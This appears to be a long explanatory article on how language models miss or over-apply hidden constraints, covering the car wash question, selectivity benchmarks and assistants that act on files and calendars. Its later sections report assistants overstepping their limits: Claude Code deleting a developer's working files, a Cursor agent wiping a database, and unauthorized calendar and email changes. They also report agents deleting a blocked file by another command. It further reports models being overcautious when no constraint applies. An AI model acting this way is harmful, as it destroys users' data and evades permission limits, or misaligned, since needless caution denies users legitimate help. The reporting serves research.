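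An irrelevant clause mostly disrupted the model's planning stage. Some of the attention heads that drew on the clause pushed the model towards the wrong plan, and others pushed against it. When Qu and Gomes strengthened the second group, the model recovered about half of the correct answers it had lost. Switching off either group ruined its performance on ordinary problems, so both groups are also useful. The clause was available to the model either way, and the outcome depended on how much weight it received.

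Training can help models ignore irrelevant context. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that training on problems with strong distractors helped models even on unfamiliar kinds of problems. Lee and colleagues rewarded a small model for identifying the useful information as well as for answering correctly. Its average score with unrelated documents rose from 35.7 to 55.5, compared with 38.1 when they rewarded only correct answers.

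### Facts in the middle of a long text

A model can also miss something important because of where it appears in the text. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a set of Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. They then varied the position of that passage. With 20 passages, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8 per cent correctly when the right passage came first, 53.8 per cent when it was tenth, and 63.2 per cent when it came last. With no passages, relying only on what it had learned in training, the model scored 56.1 per cent, slightly better than when the answer was in the middle. A version with a context window four times as large did no better on the same texts.

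Researchers disagree about the cause. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) presents a mathematical argument that the transformer's design favours the beginning and end of a text before training starts. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), a later paper with the same main title as Liu's, attributes the pattern mainly to training, because a model that learns some tasks requiring early information and others requiring recent information becomes worse at using the middle. Both explanations may be partly right. Under either one, a fact's influence depends partly on its position, which is unrelated to its importance.

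The effect has almost disappeared for simple retrieval. In tests that hide one odd sentence in a long text, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 found it only 27 per cent of the time. According to *TimeStampEval* (2025), OpenAI's later GPT-4.1 found such a sentence every time, anywhere in a million tokens (words or parts of words).

The effect still appears in harder tasks. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed an arithmetic problem either at the end or in the middle of a long text of other problems and their solutions. At 64,000 tokens, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96 per cent of the problems at the end but 8 per cent of those in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, fell from 100 to 68 per cent. Moving the problem changed the scores of the three other new models in the study, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, by at most four percentage points.

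When the surrounding problems came without solutions, however, all four new models lost between 16 and 56 points. The five older models often answered a neighbouring problem instead, which accounted for 76 per cent of their mistakes when the target problem was in the middle and 22 per cent when it was at the end. Repeating the target problem at the end of an 8,000-token text removed nearly all the loss. The models could do the arithmetic but had trouble picking out one question among many similar ones. Zhang and colleagues used only 50 problems for each condition and tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the exact figures may not apply to the strongest systems. *MGAL* (August 2026), a broader test, also found the lowest accuracy in the middle for tasks involving single words and paragraphs.

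The early results are therefore a poor guide to how well current models ignore plainly unrelated material or find one conspicuous fact. Models still find it harder to ignore material that resembles what they need. An assistant would face this problem because the finance director's message would sit among hundreds of others about meetings and figures.

### Ten events on the way to the library

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested the relevance problem more directly. The model plays a city guide for a user who wants to go to the library. The prompt lists ten things in the city, including an old café, a broken-down car, flashing windows in a distant building, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, free ice cream at a shopping mall, train delays and mimosa in bloom. The model has to decide which of these matter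 for the trip, then suggest a route.

The prompt then adds that construction has closed the path near the café and that the user also wants to take a train to a museum after the library. This is the best feature of the test because it changes which facts are relevant. The train delays didn't matter when the user was only walking to the library, but they do matter for the trip to the museum.

Oka ran the test five times on each of 12 models and on a compressed version of one of them. ChatGPT 4o graded the answers out of 60, with up to ten points each for choosing the relevant information, updating the picture of the situation, logic, adaptability, the quality of the route and clarity.

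| Model | Average score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 | 52–56 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 47.0 | 43–49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 40–49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 38–44 |
| Phi-3 | 28.0 | 28–28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 | 20–33 |
| Phi-3, compressed | 19.0 | 19–19 |
| TinyLlama v0.2 | 10.0 | 10–10 |
| TinyLlama v1.0 | 10.0 | 10–10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.4 | 0–11 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.6 | 0–13 |
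| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1.8 | 0–5 |
| Phi-1 | 0.0 | 0–0 |

The large commercial models did far better than the small open ones, some of which gave no answer at all. Oka concluded that certain commercial models were beginning to handle the problem. The exact scores are less reliable than the overall difference, because the only grader was one of the models in the test, although Oka hid the names. The prompt also doesn't say where the library or anything else is, so there is no correct route to compare the answers with. For instance, the unstable building matters only if the user would pass near it.

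A more basic limit is that the prompt lists the candidate facts and asks which ones matter, so the model never has to think of a fact that isn't on the list. Oka's results suggest that large language models can often recognize a relevant fact when they come across it, as Dreyfus's bettor does with the horse's allergy. For the budget meeting, the equivalent test would give the assistant ten messages, including the finance director's, and ask which affected the move to Thursday. Without that list, the assistant would first need a reason to look for the message. Tests of hidden constraints, which became prominent in 2026, leave the deciding condition unstated.

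## 2026: the car wash question and tests of unstated conditions

The best-known question with a hidden constraint began as a post on the social network Mastodon on 15 February 2026. A user called Kévin had told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking. He should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned.

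Four days later, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reported a larger test by Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models. Each model had to choose between "walk" and "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 of the 53 chose driving. When Opper asked ten more times, only five models chose it every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 33 never chose it, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

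Only 71.5 per cent of the 10,000 people who answered the same question chose driving. Papert had complained in 1968 about comparing machines with a person who never overlooks anything. Compared with real people, which is a fairer standard, seven of the models did well. The other 46 did worse than the average person, most of them much worse.

Some right answers came with reasons that had little to do with the car. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on the first try, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes pollution. On the next ten tries it gave the same argument but chose walking every time.

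### Why people called it a frame problem

The question soon reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, counted 943 comments there and listed the frame problem among their main themes. The comparison is good if it refers to the relevance problem. Kévin mentioned a car, a car wash and a distance, but not where the car was or that it had to come along, because nobody would think to explain that.

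The logical frame problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as largely solved, causes no trouble here. If a program represents the car's position at all, the law of inertia implies that the car stays at home when its owner walks away. In McCarthy's example of getting from home to the airport, the programmer supplied the car's position. Here a model has to take the car's position into account without being prompted, while the only number in the question draws attention to the distance.

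The car's presence is also one of the many unstated conditions behind the qualification problem. An assistant can usually assume most of these conditions, such as that the car wash is open and has water. But whether the car is there depends on the choice the user is asking about, so assuming that everything is normal doesn't help.

The question may have misled some of the humans who answered it. People rarely ask things with such an obvious answer, so a listener might conclude that the car is already at the car wash. This explanation doesn't fit the reasons that models gave. One model, quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, warned that starting the car, pulling out and finding a spot would take longer than walking, which makes sense only if the car is still at home.

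### Writing down the goal first

Jo, an independent researcher, came across the question while testing InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews. InterviewMate recommended driving when other systems recommended walking, and Jo wanted to know which part of its instructions caused this. In February 2026 Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions, with the distance changed to 100 metres.

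| Instructions given before the question | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 |
| Role and a profile of the user | 6 |
| Role and four reasoning steps | 17 |
| Role, four steps and profile | 19 |
| Role, four steps, profile and further background | 20 |

The four steps came from STAR, a method for answering interview questions. The model had to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. The profile described a user called Sarah who was at home and had her Honda Civic parked in the driveway. Even with the car's location stated, the model recommended walking in 14 of 20 cases.

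Jo attributes the success of the four steps to the second, in which the model describes the task. In all 17 correct answers, the model described a task involving the car, such as getting it to the car wash. In the three wrong ones, the task was to get the person there. A language model's later words depend on its earlier ones, so a goal that mentions the car makes "drive" a more likely conclusion. This explanation is plausible, and the gap between 17 and 6 is unlikely to be due to chance. Jo also attributes the increase from 17 to 19 to the profile and the increase from 19 to 20 to the background, but differences of one or two answers could easily be luck.

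InterviewMate itself later began to recommend walking, although its instructions included the four steps. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) investigated this in March with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the original ten lines of instructions, the model answered correctly in all 100 tries. InterviewMate's instructions had grown to more than 60 lines. With the same four steps inside them, the model answered correctly in none of 20 tries with one job candidate's profile and in six of 20 with another's.

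Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate trial, one response began with "Short answer: Walk." The model then went through the four steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. Someone reading the answer as it appeared would have seen the wrong advice first.

That response wasn't typical, though. Of the 34 answers that failed inside the long instructions, Jo's scoring found only five that mentioned the need to bring the car. In the rest, the model apparently never identified that need. The long instructions also cast the model as a job candidate and asked for answers of 30 to 60 words, and Jo didn't test these separately. The two studies show that instructions can greatly affect answers to one question in one family of models, but they don't establish which instructions caused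 the failures.

Jo never tested a version of the errand in which walking was the right answer, so the four steps might simply have made the model more likely to recommend driving.

### Selectivity

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) centers on this possibility. A model may answer "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because driving seems the safer answer to any question of this kind. Asking about a trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card can distinguish these reasons. A model that accounts for the hidden constraint should now recommend walking, while one that chooses driving as the safer answer will still recommend it.

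Li and colleagues therefore wrote questions in pairs. In the *active* version a hidden constraint applies, and in the *removed* version a small change makes it disappear. In one pair the change is from "couch" to "lamp", since a person can carry a lamp home but not a couch. Let p_A be the probability that a model chooses the cautious action, such as driving, in the active version, where it is correct. Let p_R be the probability that it chooses the same action in the removed version, where it is wrong. Selectivity is the difference:

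S = p_A − p_R

A model that always gets both versions right has a selectivity of 1. A model that always recommends driving has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so its selectivity is 0, although its accuracy on the active questions is perfect. Li and colleagues also convert selectivity into a balanced score, the average accuracy on the two versions:

½(p_A + (1 − p_R)) = (1 + S) / 2

For Claude Opus 4.6, p_A was 1.00 and p_R was 0.18, so its selectivity S was 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82 and its balanced score was (1 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.91. For GPT-5.4, p_A was 0.92 and p_R was 0.31, so its selectivity was 0.61 and its balanced score was (1 + 0.61) / 2 = 0.805.

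The formulas also show when ordinary accuracy misleads. Subtracting the balanced score from p_A gives

p_A − (1 + S) / 2 = ½(p_R − (1 − p_A))

Here p_R is how often the model applies a constraint that is absent, and 1 − p_A is how often it misses one that is present. Accuracy on the active questions therefore overstates a model's performance whenever the first rate is higher than the second. For Claude Opus 4.6, which never missed a constraint, the excess is half of 0.18, or 0.09.

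### One hundred pairs

These figures come from 100 pairs that Li and colleagues selected from 141 candidate scenarios. They had five of 22 trained annotators judge each version. They kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the right action in each version and two other checkers agreed that only the intended fact had changed. In July 2026 they asked ten models every question seven times, as a choice between two actions.

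| Model, July 2026 | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
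| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human annotators | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest accuracy on the active questions but only the fourth-highest balanced score. It chose the cautious action in both versions of 19 pairs.

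Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the annotators, and by less than the margin of error. The human figure is also somewhat too high, because Li and colleagues used the same annotators' judgements to decide which pairs to keep, and left out pairs that confused them.

Selectivity weights both kinds of mistake equally, although in everyday life their consequences can differ greatly. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, while walking there to wash the car defeats the purpose. Some caution is therefore reasonable when the user's situation is unclear. But an assistant that is cautious about everything isn't much use. One that refused to move any meeting would score perfectly on a test in which a colleague always needed something before the new date. A paired test of the budget meeting would use two inboxes that differ only in whether the finance director wants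 the figures by Wednesday or by Friday. Only the Wednesday deadline gives the assistant a reason to hesitate about moving the meeting to Thursday.

### The conditions that models miss

Before the paired test, Li and colleagues gave 14 models a broader test of 500 questions. Of these, 142 were base scenarios with an active constraint, and the models answered 84.2 per cent of them correctly on average. The table gives the average accuracy for each of the five kinds of constraint, along with the pooled results of the ten models on the later pairs.

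| Hidden constraint | Example | Broad test: correct | Pairs: cautious when it applies | Pairs: cautious when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something must be present | The car at the car wash | 61.5% | 73% | 19% |
| The means must be adequate | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% | 92% | 21% |
| A precondition must hold | The car has a flat tyre | 93.3% | 99.5% | 22% |
| The place must offer the service | A gas station may not repair tyres | 83.9% | 99.6% | 21% |
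| A step or time limit must be met | The shop is closed | 81.7% | 99.7% | 28% |

Missed constraints occur mostly in cases like the car wash, where an object has to be present. In July 2026 only 47 per cent of GPT-5.4's answers to such questions were correct, although it got every active question of the other four kinds right. Overcaution was about equally common for all five kinds.

One possible explanation is that the wording hints more strongly at the other constraints. A sofa is obviously heavy, and the word "closed" is itself a warning. In the car wash question, the car looks like an optional means of transport. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

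They did test questions that stated the constraint, for instance that the couch is far too heavy to carry. Stating it helped mainly the models that had been missing constraints. It raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points compared with adding an irrelevant clause about the colour of the couch's cover. The irrelevant clause made almost no difference by itself, unlike the distracting sentences in earlier studies of arithmetic.

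The broad test also had versions without the constraint, but they were less reliable because they differed from the originals by ten words on average, so a changed answer might have had some other cause. The grader, another language model, was a further problem. When Li and colleagues later told a similar grader which constraint a pair was about, it made the same mistake as the overcautious models and marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the versions without the constraint as wrong.

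### A shift in the decision

To see how a constraint affects a model's choice, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They used seven open models, which let researchers read the probability of each answer directly, and calculated

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking and a negative score favours driving. For comparison, they did the same with trips to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. If the hidden constraint governed the decision, the car wash score would be negative at every distance, since the car always has to be there.

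Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for a coffee shop 10 metres away and 4.9 for a car wash at the same distance. Even at 4.9, "walk" was about 134 times as likely as "drive", because e<sup>4.9</sup> is about 134. Both scores fell in much the same way as the distance grew. Among the distances tested, the model first favoured driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash, so it would have advised someone to walk a kilometre to wash a car.

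The other models showed the same pattern. The car wash lowered the score by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 on average depending on the model, and barely changed the shape of the curve. Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint *shifts* the decision but does not govern it. The model in effect weighs the need for the car against the short distance, as if a very short walk could make up for leaving the car at home.

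GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, but Li and colleagues think it did so for much the same reason. Its preference for walking to the coffee shop was weak even at 10 metres, with a score of 0.9, so a modest shift was enough to reverse it. This case is less clear than the others because a model that fully took the car into account might still favour driving more strongly over longer distances. A sloping curve therefore isn't a mistake if it never rises above zero.

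The evidence from the six other models is strong, but it covers only their immediate answers, because Li and colleagues recorded the probabilities before the models had written any reasoning. Jo's experiments suggest that a model can sometimes correct its first inclination if it writes about the goal before it answers.

### Remedies under a stricter test

Li and colleagues also tried several remedies on the 100 pairs. One was an instruction to list the conditions necessary for the goal before answering. In the broad test, this had raised the share of questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly all ten times from 65.8 to 74.8 per cent. On the pairs, it barely changed the model's accuracy on active questions and made it more cautious on removed ones, so selectivity fell by 0.04.

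Another instruction, to break the goal down into steps or resources, was close to Jo's four steps. It raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04 and lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by about 0.06. Of the 12 results across three instructions and four models, only DeepSeek R1's small gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Another instruction asked models to imagine that the most obvious resource or place in the question was unavailable. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1 applied absent constraints far more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its accuracy on the active questions hardly changed, so testing only those questions would not have revealed the harm.

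### Errands that can't succeed

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) gave the name *salience bias* to the tendency to focus on prominent details, such as a distance, and overlook what the task requires. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 questions about tasks that can't succeed as described, such as carrying sand in an open funnel, navigating by compass in a strong magnetic field, studying now to improve the result of a past exam, or paying at a supermarket with amusement park tokens. The questions include about six numbers on average. The funnel question gives the weight of the sand, the worker's walking speed and the price of each trip, and asks how many trips are necessary. The right response is to point out that the sand will run out of the funnel.

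Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, pointing out the problem and declining the task in 54.8 per cent of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5 per cent, eight models scored below 30 per cent, and MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8 per cent. The models did worse on questions with more numbers, though those questions may also have differed in other ways.

These scores don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues had a program rewrite the questions until a strong model failed them, then kept the most effective versions. Four of the 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were used in that selection.

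Models often mentioned the problem but did the task anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44 per cent of the questions and declined the task on 27 per cent. Wu and colleagues report that it complied 86 per cent of the time after recognizing the trap, but this figure excludes cases in which it recognized the trap at once and declined.

Wu and colleagues then took such cases from four models and asked about the bare fact, for example whether an open funnel can hold sand. The models answered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. The researchers infer that the models had the necessary knowledge but that the framing of the task suppressed it. This is convincing for the cases they tested, but not very surprising, since the models had already mentioned the problem in their original answers. It is weaker evidence about cases where a model never mentioned the problem.

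Wu and colleagues tested three remedies on two models, each a short instruction placed before the question:

| Instruction | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 13.4% |
| Check the basic physical requirements first, and stop if they don't hold | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| Begin with a one-sentence verdict on whether the task is feasible | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| Beware of a hidden premise that can't be true | 47.8% | 34.7% |

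The gains are large, but every task in the benchmark is impossible, so the scores can't show whether the same instructions also make a model object to possible tasks. Li and colleagues' results suggest that they might. A paired version of SaliTrap, with a bucket in place of the funnel, could answer the question.

### Newer models and a famous question

Opper continued to poll models about the car wash later in 2026, but its pages give no exact dates. Walking still received 36 of 49 votes in *I want to wash my car*, a poll of 50 models. Driving won in a poll with newer models, where Opper recorded votes for it from Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

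By then the question was famous, which makes a correct answer hard to interpret, because the model may have found or remembered it rather than reasoned about the car. Claude Fable 5 described the question as "a classic trick question". In another of Opper's polls, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which can search the web, referred to the "AI car wash test" and explained how models usually fail it.

Li and colleagues' pairs are a better test of newer models, but their scores stop in July 2026, before that autumn's models were released. The pairs could still identify a model that had only memorized the famous answer, because that model would also recommend driving to the car wash to buy a gift card.

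## 2025 and 2026: assistants that act on files, calendars and accounts

A user can ignore bad advice about the car wash, but an assistant with access to the user's files and accounts can act on its own bad judgement, sometimes before the user has seen it. The car wash question fits into a few sentences, but this kind of assistant must also decide which messages and files to open, foresee what else its action will change, and recognize when to stop and ask.

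Suppose a user asks an assistant to move Wednesday's meeting with a client to Friday at the same time. A colleague is coming from another city to attend. The request divides the user's affairs roughly like this:

- *What changes:* the date of the meeting, in the user's calendar and in everyone else's.
- *What stays the same:* the time of day, the guest list, the agenda, the documents, and nearly everything else in the user's accounts.
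- *What might be affected:* the room, the colleague's train ticket, a call on Tuesday to prepare, a price offer to the client that expires on Thursday, and all the later meetings if this one repeats every week.

STRIPS would handle the first two groups with its lists of changes. Nobody can write a general list for the third, because it depends on what these particular people have arranged. The colleague has a $200 ticket for Wednesday that the railway won't refund or exchange. The only record of it in the user's accounts is a forwarded booking confirmation, which mentions neither the client nor the meeting.

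### Choosing what to look at

Models become less reliable as they take in more text, so having an assistant read everything as a precaution can itself cause errors. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested this with 15 office and data tasks in simulated email, calendars, spreadsheets and other services. In one task, the model collects final exam dates from course pages and emails, then enters them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stayed the same while the amount of material grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens.

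| Tasks completed | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Some of the decline has simple causes. Claude Opus 4.5 has a context window of 200,000 tokens, so the largest version didn't fit, and a version with more courses can mean more exams to record. But window size can't explain all of the decline, because Claude had already lost almost a third of its score at 64,000 tokens, and Gemini's window holds over a million. Zeng and colleagues found that most models stopped searching once the material passed about 96,000 tokens, although there was more to read. An assistant that stops early might read the client's messages and never reach the booking confirmation. According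 to *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), length can lower performance even when the extra text contains nothing distracting.

Designers therefore try to show the model only part of what is available. The most common method is retrieval, in which a program searches the user's data for words or meanings similar to the request and gives the model the best matches. A search for the client's name will find the invitation and the price offer but not the train ticket.

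Another method is to replace the older parts of a long session with a summary when the context window fills up. The program writes the summary before anyone knows what will matter later, so it can leave out something essential. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding assistants misusing files. They attributed 28 of these partly to instructions that the assistant lost from its context when the program shortened a long session.

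Stored memory carries facts about the user from one conversation to the next, such as that the user is a vegetarian. Many assistants add these facts to every new conversation. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models questions along with memories from unrelated parts of the user's life. Irrelevant memories distorted the median model's answers in 53 per cent of cases. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that caused failures. They tested only conversation, without tools. With tools, the same mistake could be more embarrassing, because an assistant that remembers the user's medical appointments might mention one to a client as the reason for rescheduling a meeting.

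Retrieving only some of the memories doesn't solve this, because memory systems tend to return something even when nothing is relevant. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini questions unrelated to its stored memories of the user. It scored 99.9 out of 100 for avoiding needless personal remarks when it had no memory, and between 38 and 78 with four different memory systems. Across the benchmark, models gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjustment for length. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) grouped memories by subject instead of listing them together. Their best version reduced needless personalization by a modest 8.8 per cent on average.

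### Models that search their own context

Summaries and stored memories both involve choosing before the need is known. A recursive language model, which Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) proposed in *Recursive Language Models*, makes the choice afterwards. It works in four steps:

1. A program stores the whole text outside the context window. It tells the model how long the text is, shows it the beginning, and explains how to get at the rest.
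2. The model writes code to inspect the text, for example by splitting a mailbox into messages or searching for a name.
3. Where a piece needs interpreting, the code sends it to another language model with a question. It can do this in a loop, for thousands of pieces.
4. The code stores and combines the replies. The first model sees short extracts from the results, and then either writes more code or gives its answer.

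In one test, the questions required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a text of 32,000 tokens. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the text directly, and no better when it worked from summaries. It scored 58.0 as a recursive model, which can call other models, and 76.0 when those models could call further models.

Another test gave GPT-5 a question and 1,000 documents, between 6 and 11 million tokens in all, with the evidence spread over several of them. The recursive version answered 91.3 per cent correctly, compared with 70.5 per cent for one that summarized as it read. An ordinary coding assistant with the documents in a file did slightly better, at 94.0 per cent, so keeping the text outside the context window and searching it was apparently enough for that task. Calling other models made the difference when almost everything in the text mattered, since the same coding assistant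 scored only 4.8 on the pairs test.

In *Context as an Environment*, Lin, Ang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to an assistant's own history. Their system, Scroll, keeps a complete record of messages and tool results, and the model writes code to retrieve parts of it. With Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, Scroll completed 86.7 per cent of the LOCA-bench tasks at 256,000 tokens. Part of the improvement over the scores in the table probably comes from the newer model. A search finds only what the model looks for, so when old material leaves the window, Scroll keeps an index of short headlines there to show the model that the material exists.

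For the client meeting, an assistant could write a loop that uses a smaller model to check whether each message from the past month depends on the meeting being on Wednesday. The booking confirmation is for a train to the user's city that morning, so the loop has a reasonable chance of finding it. But the assistant would still need a reason to run this search for a routine request.

### What else the action changes

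Even an assistant that has read the right messages may change more than it should. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured this with 201 tasks involving simulated email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of changes the user authorized, and a program checks the assistant's changes against it. Across eleven models, 15.2 per cent of runs included at least one unauthorized change, and about half of those runs had effects that people outside the organization could see. The rate was 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two completed similar numbers of tasks.

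Ambiguous requests caused more than half of the problems. In one such request, the user wants to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan", but Alice has sent two with that subject. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but they went ahead without asking 38.8 per cent of the time. They made unauthorized changes in 8.4 per cent of runs on the unambiguous tasks.

The rate was also higher for connected items, at 22.1 per cent when the item was part of something larger, such as an email thread or a series of meetings, compared with 9.4 per cent when it stood more or less alone. One typical mistake was to confuse a single meeting with the whole series. If the client meeting repeats every week, an assistant could easily move all of them to Friday.

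One of the benchmark's examples closely resembles the client meeting. The user asks to move a review to 11 a.m., the guests include people from partner organizations, and the assistant breaks the rules if it sends them new invitations. That seems too strict, because somebody has to tell the partners and many users would expect the assistant to do it. When three people judged a sample of 106 changes, they reached no clear majority on 28. They agreed with the benchmark on 72 of the other 78. The exact rates therefore depend on a debatable standard, but the rate for ambiguous requests stayed far above the rest when the researchers counted only changes visible to outsiders.

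### The folders that led somewhere else

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had deleted 48,218 working files in less than two minutes. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026), the developer had told it to copy some files, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten tasks went well, and the eleventh was to rebuild the test copy, which meant deleting the old one.

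The old copy contained 614 folders that were really pointers to the developer's working files elsewhere on the disk. Claude Code didn't recognize them as pointers, followed them, and deleted what it found. It removed roughly 55,550 files, of which it should have removed only about 7,300. It also destroyed the Git history, the stored earlier versions of files that the developer needed to recover the rest. This account relies on the developer's own Reddit post, which is no longer available, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* puts "allegedly" in its headline.

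The unstated condition was that everything inside the test copy belonged to the test copy. This is usually true, so few people would think to check it. The developer's clear instruction to protect the originals didn't help because Claude Code apparently didn't identify the files it was deleting as originals. This is the ramification problem again, in the form that separation logic guards against, where two names refer to the same place.

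A person watching an assistant may have no time to step in. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that in April an assistant in the programming tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Assistants often don't notice the damage themselves. In 68 per cent of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the assistant had reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 40 per cent of the cases with a known outcome, nobody could fully recover the files. These figures come from people who had something to complain about, so they don't show how often such accidents happen.

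### Three safeguards and the old planners

A dry run lists what an action would do without doing it. If Claude Code had first listed the true location of every file it was about to delete, the list would have included 48,218 files outside the test copy. A dry run is much less useful when the model writes the list from its own expectations. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tried this by telling three models to list their intended changes before making any. Unauthorized changes became less frequent for all three, but the reduction was statistically significant only for Qwen 3.5 Plus, whose rate fell from 24.3 to 13.0 per cent. Like the add and delete lists in STRIPS, such a list leaves out any effect that its author didn't foresee.

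An assistant doesn't need to foresee the effects of its actions if they can be undone. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an assistant's changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts them. After each command, it reports which files changed, and the assistant can restore an earlier state. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, assistants noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the assistant like part of the job, but the user could still reject them.

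STRIPS updated its record of the world from those lists, whereas YoloFS runs the command and records what happened. This is an advance on the ramification problem, because the record includes indirect effects that nobody predicted. It works because every change to a file goes through the file system. No comparable system records all the consequences of moving a meeting. The assistant can move the calendar entry back, but it can't unsend the message to the client, and the fact that the colleague's ticket is now worthless won't appear in any log of changes.

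For actions that nobody can undo, the remaining safeguard is to limit what the assistant may do without permission. A permission works like a precondition in STRIPS. The limit must apply to the effect, not just to a particular command. Zhong and colleagues found assistants that, when they couldn't delete a file with one command, deleted it with another. Frequent requests for permission also wear people out. In 80 of the 290 reports, one cause was that the user had let the assistant proceed without approval.

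*Task Success Is Not Enough* tested models that were told to stop and ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named. With this instruction, GPT-5.4's rate of unauthorized changes fell from 18.3 to 5.2 per cent, but the share of tasks it completed also fell, from 95.7 to 79.1 per cent. The benchmark doesn't simulate the rest of the conversation, so some of those unfinished tasks may have needed only a "yes" from the user, though a real user would still have had to give it.

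### When to ask

Let *p* be the chance that a hidden constraint applies, *L* the loss if the assistant acts anyway, and *c* what a question costs the user in time and patience. If the answer would reveal the constraint in time to avoid the loss, the assistant should ask whenever

p × L > c

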